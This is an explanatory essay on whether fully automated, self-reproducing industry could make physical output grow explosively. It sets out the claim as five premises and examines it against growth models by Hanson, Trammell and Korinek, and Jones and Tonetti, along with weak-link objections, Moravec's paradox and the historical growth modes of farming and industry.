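# Could robots that build robots make physical labour grow explosively?

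## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output driven by automated industry that builds more automated industry. Factories today need human workers, who can't be manufactured. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, an economy could manufacture more workers as it now manufactures more trucks. Some researchers conclude that the number of robots, and the industry around them, would double about once a year and later faster. Others expect growth to stay near its historical rates because factories take years to build, because parts, energy or minerals run short, or because people continue to do some tasks.

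Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the case for explosive growth in physical labour in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note they label rough, published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue along the same lines in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). On industry, both papers mostly examine what would follow from full automation, the condition in which machines can do every task needed for production, physical and cognitive, at competitive cost. Whether and when that condition will hold is a separate question, and an estimate of how fast robots would multiply under full automation is not evidence that it is coming.

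"Robot" here means any machine that does physical work under automatic control. Examples include welding arms, driverless trucks, chemical plants that run themselves, and humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped and can work in places and with tools made for people. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoids, because people designed most existing equipment for human bodies, but they expect more specialised shapes to prevail later.

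### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers on this subject often call the outcome a singularity, which causes much confusion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, three of which matter for robots.

The oldest explosion argument is about intelligence and comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats this as the core sense of "singularity" and uses the word only in that sense. Vernor Vinge, the novelist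 who introduced the term, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without such intelligence there would be only "a glut of technical riches".

The word "singularity" has a different meaning in mathematics, where a finite-time singularity occurs when a growth model reaches infinity at a definite date. Chalmers gives the example of computers that design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which is physically impossible. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible. He reads such a singularity as a sign that some change of regime lies ahead and that the model will stop applying before that date.

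Economists tend to use "explosive growth" to mean a jump to a much faster rate of growth. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. His tests on American data suggested that the boundary was not near, but they concerned computing and information, not robots. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate from a growth rate that climbs without limit, and both of these from output that becomes infinite in finite time. The Industrial Revolution was a rise of the first kind, taking world growth from near zero to a little over two per cent a year.

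The claim about robots concerns an explosion in the economists' sense, which does not require infinite growth or machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers can do the work of skilled people. The economy in that model doubles in a matter of months, although nothing in it is smarter than a human. An industrial explosion therefore does not depend on Good's argument, which could be right even if factories never keep pace with the software.

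### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

In a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh lathe adds little because nobody is free to run it. Adding an eleventh machinist as well raises output by a tenth. This is an example of what economists call constant returns to scale, where doubling the workers, tools and factories roughly doubles the goods produced. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses this rule to explain why economies do not grow explosively now. Owners can turn extra output into more lathes but not into more machinists, whose number depends on births and schooling and hardly responds to what factories produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about the past two centuries of mechanisation, in which human labour complemented machines and so became the bottleneck whenever machines accumulated.

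A robot that can run the lathe removes that limit, provided somebody can build the robot with the workshop's output. Labour and capital then grow together. Growth is still exponential, as it is today, but with a much shorter doubling time. The growth rate itself keeps rising only if something else happens too, such as robots and AI systems making each new generation of machines cheaper or better. In the revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone may not.

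The claim depends on robots being able to do all the essential tasks. If machines take over nearly every task but one essential task still needs a person, that task becomes a weak link, and the number of people who can do it again limits total output. 80,000 Hours concedes that the explosion might never start if robots remain unable to do enough tasks, or if the law may not let them. A sceptic can also object while granting perfect robots, because under constant returns output doubles only when every input doubles, and building a second million robots does not create a second copper deposit. 80,000 Hours therefore goes too far when it holds that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that such robots are impossible.

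### The claim as five premises

Chalmers recommends writing a speculative argument as numbered premises, because this shows exactly what an opponent has to deny. The argument about robots has the following premises.

1. **Machines can do all the physical work that production needs, at competitive cost.** Counts of working robots and tests of their abilities bear on this, as do forecasts of when the gaps will close.
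2. **That work includes making machines.** Engineers who study self-copying systems measure closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a system can supply for itself.
3. **A machine soon repays its cost.** If a robot earns its own price in a year and its owner spends all of it on a second robot, the stock doubles in a year. National accounts, which record what industries own and what they produce, give a rough idea of the real payback time.
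4. **Owners reinvest the proceeds in more machines.** MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could double in two years if they made nothing but more factories. With three quarters of capacity on that job, doubling takes about 2.5 years. With half, it takes 3.4. Forecasts of demand and regulation bear on how large the share would be.
5. **The other inputs can expand at the same pace.** Studies of energy, minerals and waste heat give the outer limits. Records of how fast factories and parts suppliers have grown, in wartime for example, show nearer ones.

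If all five premises hold, the robot stock and physical output grow far faster than anything on record. Economists can use growth theory to test whether that conclusion follows from the premises, and economic history to check whether growth rates have ever jumped before, and by how much.

The first two premises mostly determine whether there is an explosion at all, and the other three how fast it goes. If no machine can do some essential task, the loop stops, or at least slows to the pace of the people who do that task. A payback time of two years instead of one halves the growth rate but leaves the loop running. Chalmers qualifies his own premises with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. The robot argument needs the same proviso, and premise 4 includes much of it, since owners may prefer to consume and governments may refuse permits.

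### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

AI-directed human labour needs no new robots, because people do the physical work while AI systems plan it and coach them in real time through a phone or another device with a camera and microphone. The estimate of its potential multiplies three possible gains in output. The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good direction might double output. The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. Office workers displaced by AI could move into manual work, which might double it again. The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

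The tenfold figure is a guess with some data behind it, and it is probably too high. A top firm may be productive partly because it employs top workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the manual workforce without doubling its equipment also recreates the workshop problem in reverse, with too many machinists for the lathes. However, the three factors leave out any improvement beyond today's best human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think possible. Whatever its size, the gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. A tenfold rise spread over ten years would mean growth of about 26% a year, which would then stop.

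Compounding starts with the autonomous factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to replace human labour gradually, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the strongest advantage until machines do those better too. Machines across many factories would reproduce collectively, some making parts for machines that make parts for others, so no single robot would need to build a copy of itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year for the early part of this stage.

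They use "nanotechnology" to mean very small machines that build structures to order, near atomic scale. They expect it to be faster still because small things take less time to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large animals, for example, and a small object has more surface area relative to its mass for taking in material. These are analogies from biology and basic engineering, and nobody has such machines. The five premises do not depend on nanotechnology.

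Davidson and Hadshar expect all of this to start after the software loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They argue that AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical production, that people leave plenty of documents showing how they do desk work while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and that purely virtual tasks avoid the frictions of the real world. They also expect the physical loop to run more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, whereas they think robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. That range is too wide to settle much, because at the fast end robot technology would improve faster than chips. Their better reason is that each round of the physical loop takes longer, a measure called generation time. A company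 that has trained a capable AI model can run millions of copies at once, but one that has designed a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

The slower industrial loop may still go further. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns to stop the software loop fairly soon, while industry could keep accelerating until it meets physical limits. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill say the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

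### What to count, and how fast it doubles

The robot stock is the number of robots in working use, and robot production is the number that factories make in a year. The two are easy to confuse, but production can double while the stock grows by much less. Suppose the world has 5 million robots, makes 600,000 a year and scraps 400,000. The stock grows by 4%. With production doubled to 1.2 million and the other figures unchanged, the stock grows by 16%.

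Physical output, meaning the quantity of steel, buildings, machines and other goods, can diverge from both numbers. A robot that replaces a person on an existing line adds one to the robot stock but may add nothing to output. AI-directed human labour would raise output without adding any robots. In a robot count, a small gripping arm also counts the same as a mining truck.

GDP is the market value of final goods and services, which can grow at a different rate from physical output, so MacAskill and Moorhouse define the industrial explosion in physical terms. When one sector becomes far more productive, its prices fall and spending shifts towards sectors that have not improved, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, became hugely more productive and now makes up less than one per cent of American GDP. Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactures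 and half on personal care, and factories then make ten times as much at a tenth of the price while care stays the same. GDP rises 5.5-fold if output is valued at the old prices, but only 1.8-fold at the new ones. New products make the comparison harder because they have no old price.

For any of these quantities, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate, so something that grows at 7% a year doubles in about ten years. Going from roughly 5 million robots to 8 billion, or one per person, is a 1,600-fold increase, which takes about 10.6 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar report that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people still running the factories. Reaching 8 billion would take about 64 years at that pace and about 11 years at one doubling a year.

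The starting number hardly matters, because starting with 10 million robots instead of 5 million shortens the wait by only one doubling, which takes six years in the slow case and one year in the fast case. The doubling time matters a great deal, and so does the assumption that it stays constant to the end. In the last year of the fast case, the stock grows from 4 billion to 8 billion, so factories must make 4 billion robots that year, plus replacements for any that wear out. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

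## Growth models in which labour can be manufactured

The workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists is a small version of the Solow-Swan model, the standard model of economic growth. Output depends on labour and on capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment that people have produced. Each year people save part of the output and turn it into new capital, while some of the old capital wears out.

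A common growth model makes output proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, so doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce initially produces half a unit of output a year per unit of capital, saves half its output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital grows at 20% a year at first. But as machines are added, there are fewer people to run each one, so output per unit of capital falls until saving only replaces what wears out. With these numbers, growth stops when capital has risen about 11-fold and output only 2.2-fold. Lasting growth then has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put this growth at roughly 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

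### Output proportional to capital

Once robots can do all the work, labour is part of capital, and doubling capital doubles output. If a is the yearly output of one unit of capital, s the share of output that owners save and d the share of capital that wears out, then capital and output both grow at the rate

g = s·a − d.

In the last example, the growth rate is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20, or 20% a year, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 years. No term in the formula falls as capital accumulates, so growth continues at that rate until some other input runs short. Trammell and Korinek describe *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. It is also the inverse of the payback time, so a value of 0.5 means that a machine takes two years to produce output worth its own cost.

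The formula gives fast growth only if the values assumed for s and a are high enough. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper on American growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an investment rate of 20%, a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output (so a is 0.4) and wear of 5% a year. Those values give growth of 3% a year, which is about the rate in their model's starting year. Replacing every worker with a robot would therefore remove the diminishing returns but leave growth roughly where it is, unless owners also saved more or capital became more productive. Growth might even be slower at first, since the robots would add to the capital needed for each unit of output. Output would double every year if s × a were about 0.74, which owners could reach by reinvesting three quarters of all output in capital that repays its cost in a year. Whether capital could ever repay its cost that fast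 is an empirical question, so some researchers use input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other.

Saving might also change once machines earn most of the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, which would raise s. They also cite models in which most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend it, which would lower it. They show that if a keeps rising, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, under common assumptions about how investors weigh present against future consumption. The exception is an economy in which people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

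Machines can multiply even if robots don't replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which robots do all the work of making machines, but producing consumer goods and services still takes people. Capital then grows exponentially, and consumption grows at a fraction of that rate. If machines grow at 20% a year and account for a third of the value of consumer production, consumption grows at about 7%. An industrial explosion, measured in steel and machines, could therefore happen alongside much slower growth in what people buy.

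### Hanson's model of machine workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* estimates the size of the acceleration. In his model, output is A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The labour term L adds together people and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Such machines cost as much as other computers, and the price of both falls steadily.

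While machine workers are expensive, nobody buys them, and wages rise with output per person, as they do today. Once they are cheap enough, investors buy them until an additional one would earn the same as any other computer. From then on wages fall about as fast as computer prices, because an employer can always buy a machine instead. Human incomes can still rise if people own a constant share of the capital.

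Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling in 16 years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling in 18 months.

This growth is faster than a real economy could manage because the model assumes that capital never wears out, factories can instantly produce any kind of capital, and a machine worker can fill any job. Hanson nonetheless calls his figures conservative, because the three exponents add up to only 0.77. Doubling people, computers and all other capital together therefore less than doubles output, whereas the formula g = s·a − d assumes that doubling capital alone doubles output.

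If computer prices stop falling, Hanson's growth equation gives 4.3% growth a year with machine workers, the same as without them. If prices fall by 10% a year, it gives 16%, a doubling time of just over four years. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from the assumption that machine workers get cheaper as quickly as computers did when Hanson wrote. That might suit a worker that consists of software on a chip, but a robot also has motors, gearboxes and a frame. Applying the 18-month figure to robots would require evidence that the prices of these parts would fall as fast.

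The results are also very sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by a fifth, with slower general technological progress to keep present growth the same, brings the doubling time below six months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate exists. Hanson kept to the version with a fixed rate of technical progress for this reason, and defended the fast growth it predicts partly by pointing to earlier jumps in world growth.

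He also modelled a case in which people keep some jobs, for instance because customers value being served by a human. With an exponent of 0.05 for these jobs, the doubling time rises only from 18 to 27 months. The effect is small because, in an equation of this form, machines can always make up for missing people, though at a declining rate. Economists who expect slow growth dispute that machines can always do this.

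### Automating research as well as production

Prices fall because people find better ways to make things, and machines may come to find them too. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models automation as machines taking over one task after another in producing both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, explosive growth is possible if machines fully automate the production of both, but tasks that resist automation may hold growth back.

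If robots make all goods, the economy grows at a constant rate, such as 20% a year. Machine researchers raise a in the growth formula, so the growth rate increases over time. If better designs raise a by 5% a year from a starting value of 0.5, growth rises from 20% to 36% after ten years and 63% after twenty. In some models with a stronger feedback from output to research, output reaches infinity at a definite date. According to Trammell and Korinek, how much machine researchers could achieve without robots depends partly on whether many of them can usefully work in parallel.

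Land and minerals complicate this, because machines can't reproduce them. Trammell and Korinek treat all such resources as one fixed input that receives 5% of income, with capital receiving the rest. Capital then has diminishing returns again, but they are much weaker. If growth starts at 20% a year, with the same saving and wear as before and no new technology, it slows to about 13% by the time capital has grown a thousandfold. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth is 20% a year when capital receives 95% of income, compared with 1.5% when it receives a third.

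This treatment's weakness is that it lets machines substitute for land and minerals without limit. In the example without new technology, capital would multiply almost 100 trillion times before growth stopped, which is more than any planet could hold. A resource that other inputs can't replace so easily would halt growth earlier, as Trammell and Korinek acknowledge. They think a hard limit is unlikely soon, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. The income share is weak evidence, though, because an input that is cheap at today's output could become scarce if output grew a thousandfold.

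### Who pays for the machines

The growth formula also leaves out whose savings buy the new machines. In a partly automated economy, some of the money comes from workers, and automation may reduce their wages. Automating too quickly at the start could therefore cut off the funding for more machines.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft dated 6 October, study when that danger ends. They call the point where savings from machine income alone cover the cost of continuing to automate "automation breakaway". Their model has three inputs: ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and expanded by investors like equipment. The owners of each input save a fixed share of their income.

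Suppose an economy earns 100. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of it, while machine owners receive 40 and save two fifths. Workers therefore save 6 and owners save 16, so an automation programme that costs 20 needs some of the workers' savings. Now suppose further automation lowers total income to 95 but raises the owners' share to 60. The owners then save 24 and can pay for the programme alone. Edhan and Hellman prove this result in general: automation can bring an economy closer to the point where machine income alone finances it, even when it initially reduces output. Adding artificial labour always increases the savings available from machine income, but it lowers workers' income only if artificial and human labour are close enough substitutes.

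In Edhan and Hellman's model, investors who look ahead expect wages to shrink, so they start to rely less on workers' savings before those savings stop being useful. Breakaway is a financial condition, which Edhan and Hellman distinguish from machines' technical ability to copy themselves. An economy could meet this condition and still grow slowly if machines take many years to repay their cost. The paper bears mainly on premise 4, that owners reinvest the proceeds. Edhan and Hellman add that who the owners are matters, as well as how willing they are to save.

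### Weak links

The main objection from economic theory is that some weak links may remain. How much they limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a spare left shoe is useless however cheap it is. Two brands of the same fuel have a very high elasticity.

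A standard equation gives machine work M and human work H equal weight. When the elasticity is 0.5 it simplifies to

output = 2 × M × H / (M + H).

If human work stays fixed at 1, one unit of machine work gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82, and a hundred give 1.98. Output approaches 2 but never exceeds it, however much machine work is added. Average speed behaves the same way when someone walks a journey with two equal legs at a constant pace. Even if a train covered one leg instantly, the average speed would only double, because the traveller would still have to walk the other leg.

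The table shows output for several elasticities, with human work fixed at 1 throughout.

| Machine work | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

Hanson's equation has an elasticity of 1, which is why human-only jobs slow growth so little in his model. When the elasticity is below 1, unlimited output on some tasks can raise total output only up to a limit, which Jones and Tonetti calculate from the share of income those tasks now receive. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Unlimited machine output on all cognitive tasks, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than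 a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

They support the low value with studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity among tasks must be lower still, because those studies also capture firms that automate tasks. They also cite the income from computers. Computing power has multiplied enormously, yet its share of value added by American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. With an elasticity above 1, a fall in the price of computing should have raised that share.

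Both findings describe machines that could do some tasks and not others, so they can't show how an economy would behave if machines could do them all. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, once a machine can do a task, it is a perfect substitute for a person at that task. Only the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A firm with robots that can do every task puts more of them on whichever task is limiting its output. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the weak links, and this follows from the model.

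### How slowly automation has spread

How long people will keep doing the last human tasks is then an empirical question. To approach it, Jones and Tonetti looked at past automation. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool built on a language model, list a hundred or more tasks that each industry needed throughout the period studied, then mark which ones machines were doing in each decade. They call this step a "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year machines took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did.

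Jones and Tonetti combined these shares with official data on output, capital and wages. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had only done the tasks already automated in 1950. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and workers don't account for.

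The estimate depends heavily on how the language model sorted the tasks. If automation actually proceeded at half the measured pace, the guaranteed gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti must also assume that industries tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible but has not been measured.

In a model built to project future growth, firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, and some output pays for research that improves the machines. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, which leads to more automation. The model uses an elasticity of 0.3, investment of 20% of output and human improvement of 0.5% a year. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap measured for private business. In another, the whole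 economy has the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points.

At the pace of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. For 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. At the pace of the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

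These figures come from the version of 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. Slides dated 1 May for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show the fast case reaching 13% by 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March version.

In the slow version, long-run growth is faster than the early decades suggest. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth at the private-business pace eventually settles at 19% a year. That figure depends heavily on a measure of how strongly growth feeds back into further growth, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, at 0.98 it would be 49%, and above 1 growth explodes.

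The slow acceleration is evidence about when full automation might arrive, not about how fast robots would multiply afterwards. Hanson's 18 months and Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% don't contradict each other, because Hanson assumes machines can already do every job, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how long it would take to reach that point if the past is a guide.

Past data may not be a good guide to growth with AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that its parameters come from decades in which AI did very little. AI might change those parameters, for example by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as an input that investment can expand, which would reduce the main drag on growth in the model. He concedes that these extensions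 are much easier to propose than to build.

Bayesian Investor goes further and expects robots with general human-level ability around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The forecast rests largely on how quickly AI systems have improved at cognitive tests, and on the claim that progress in physical work will follow the same pattern. That claim is the weakest part of the forecast and is open to a well-known objection.

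### Physical work as the last bottleneck

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Humans and their ancestors evolved sight, balance and grip over millions of years, but had almost no time to evolve skill at chess. If the paradox continues to hold, AI could take over office work while people still do much of the physical work, which would stop the robot loop at premise 1.

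*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adapts a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, machines can do any human task given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Machines therefore take over every task that growth depends on, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara divides the tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumes that the physical ones need far more computing power to automate, in some cases an infinite amount. If even one essential physical task needs an infinite amount, people keep doing it and keep a constant share of income.

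The physical labour bottleneck slows growth in Bara's main equation but doesn't stop it, because the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 1. If the two kinds of work have equal weight and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 10% a year even if the number and productivity of physical workers never change. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would soon level off.

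In Bara's numerical example of the delay, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by 20% annually. With about half a million workers to replace, machines can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

The 92-year estimate should be disregarded. About 80 of those years come from assuming a ten-million-to-one gap between the two kinds of work. Elsewhere Bara puts the world's AI computing power at 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example seems to treat it as operations per year. A year has about 30 million seconds, and with that correction the same equations give about six years to automate the physical work. Neither figure is very informative about robots, since a robot also needs working hands,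 which computing power doesn't supply.

Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine could do all human work at some finite price, however high, rising wages would eventually make it worth buying, even if the machine never improved. But this could take a very long time. If a robot costs ten times too much to compete with a worker and wages grow by 2% a year, it becomes competitive after about 115 years. If its cost also falls by 10% a year, it takes about 19 years. Predictions of an industrial explosion soon therefore depend on robots becoming cheaper and better, not on rising wages.

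### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder answers the weak-links objection without assuming perfect robots. Suppose production consists of 20 equally large tasks, all done by people, and machines take over 19 of them. The people who did those 19 can move to the last one, which then has 20 times as much labour as before. Output can grow about twentyfold before a shortage of people stops it.

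The reply shows that the earlier result, in which unlimited machines only doubled output, depends on holding human work fixed. If people had been doing both halves of the work, those released from the automated half could have moved to the other, doubling the human input there and raising output fourfold. Jones and Tonetti's equations include the same effect, as a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. When tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the equations give exactly Binder's factor of 20. Any substitution makes the gain larger.

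Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year, or 15 years at the 3.5-year doubling time from the growth formula. A weak link of this size would let an industrial explosion begin but then stop it, and growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the last task. The ceiling on growth depends on the share of tasks left to people, and is fivefold if they do one task in five and a hundredfold if they do one in a hundred.

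But by Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of the tasks in American private business, so people work on only the other 19%. If machines come to do 95%, the workforce will be concentrated on 5% of tasks instead of 19%, and each remaining task will get 3.8 times as much labour. Output can then rise at most 3.8-fold if tasks can't substitute for one another. With an elasticity of 0.3 and unlimited capital on the automated tasks, output could rise about 8.5-fold under their equations. Binder's figure holds only if "one task in 20" means a twentieth of the work that people do today.

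It also assumes that everyone who loses a job can do the one that remains. If 5% of the workforce does it now and a quarter of the others can learn it, labour on that task rises less than sixfold. If only a tenth can learn it, labour rises less than threefold. Workers would also have to retrain quickly. For the human input to keep up with an economy that doubles every year, the share of workers on the task has to double every year too, from 5% to 80% in four years. In the fourth year alone, 40% of the workforce would have to change occupation, which isn't realistic if the work takes several years to learn.

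Moravec's paradox supports Binder on this point. If the tasks robots can't do are ones nearly everyone finds easy, such as picking up oddly shaped objects or feeling whether a connector has clicked into place, retraining might take days. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades are less encouraging. They include caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal.

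But most of that list has little to do with making machines. A country can have too few kindergarten teachers while its robot factories double in size, as in Trammell and Korinek's case where only consumer production needs people. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that the jobs left to people won't be ones that an expanding industry needs. Electricians are a possible exception, since new factories need wiring, though wiring a new building to a standard plan is easier to automate than repairing an old one. Human oversight could be another, because if the law requires a person to approve each new plant or inspect each dangerous process, robot production will still need human labour however capable the robots are.

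Human services can still slow industry indirectly, by taking workers it needs. As incomes rise, people may want more care and teaching from other people. If half the workforce goes into such jobs, only the other half can move to the industrial weak link, and Binder's twentyfold increase falls to tenfold at most.

However, a shortage of people for one task would make that task very expensive, so whoever automated it would earn a great deal. Coey criticises Jones and Tonetti's model on this ground, because in it new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottleneck. Whether that research succeeds depends on why the task was hard to automate. Spending more on engineering may help if a robot hand wears out too quickly, but it won't remove a legal requirement for a human signature.

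## What economic history shows about past accelerations

World output has accelerated at least twice, after people took up farming about 10,000 years ago and again during the Industrial Revolution. These cases are evidence against the idea that growth of a few per cent a year is a fixed feature of economies, but they are much weaker evidence about when another acceleration might come or how large it would be.

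### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, whose model of machine workers gave an 18-month doubling time, looked for a pattern in past accelerations in growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he divides history into "growth modes", long periods in which output takes a roughly constant time to double, until a faster-growing kind of economy overtakes the old one.

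*Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, gives the main figures. During 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, or 250 times as fast. In the industrial era, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming rate.

Hanson infers that another 60- to 250-fold jump in the growth rate would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits better with another estimate in the 1998 paper, where the underlying doubling time of industry is 6.3 years and the change from farming to industry is treated as still incomplete.

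That estimate comes from one of two equations Hanson fitted to the same history. The first adds separate exponential terms, and the second blends them so that a transition can be gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, separate terms | Doubling time, blended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
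| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if jumps stay similar | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

Both equations fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they give very different forecasts for the next mode. The yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect from robots is within the first range and far outside the second. The forecast of when the next mode begins is no more certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the hunting or farming mode, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, according to the blended equation. Hanson also tried a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which gives 2072.

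These numbers rest on only two or three past jumps, so none of them deserves much weight. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson himself wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. His argument about what could cause another jump is more useful. Progress in farming, mining, energy or construction alone could not transform a rich economy because each is too small a part of it, whereas about two thirds of income goes directly to wages. He therefore expects a large acceleration only from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour.

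### More people, more ideas

Hanson's equations describe the jumps but don't explain them. The best-known explanation starts from the fact that everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it. A larger population produces more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and those people produce still more ideas. Population should then grow faster as it gets larger.

The economist Michael Kremer tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that go back a million years. His equations imply that whenever the population doubled, its growth rate rose by a factor of 2 to 2.3, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The relationship held until about 1960.

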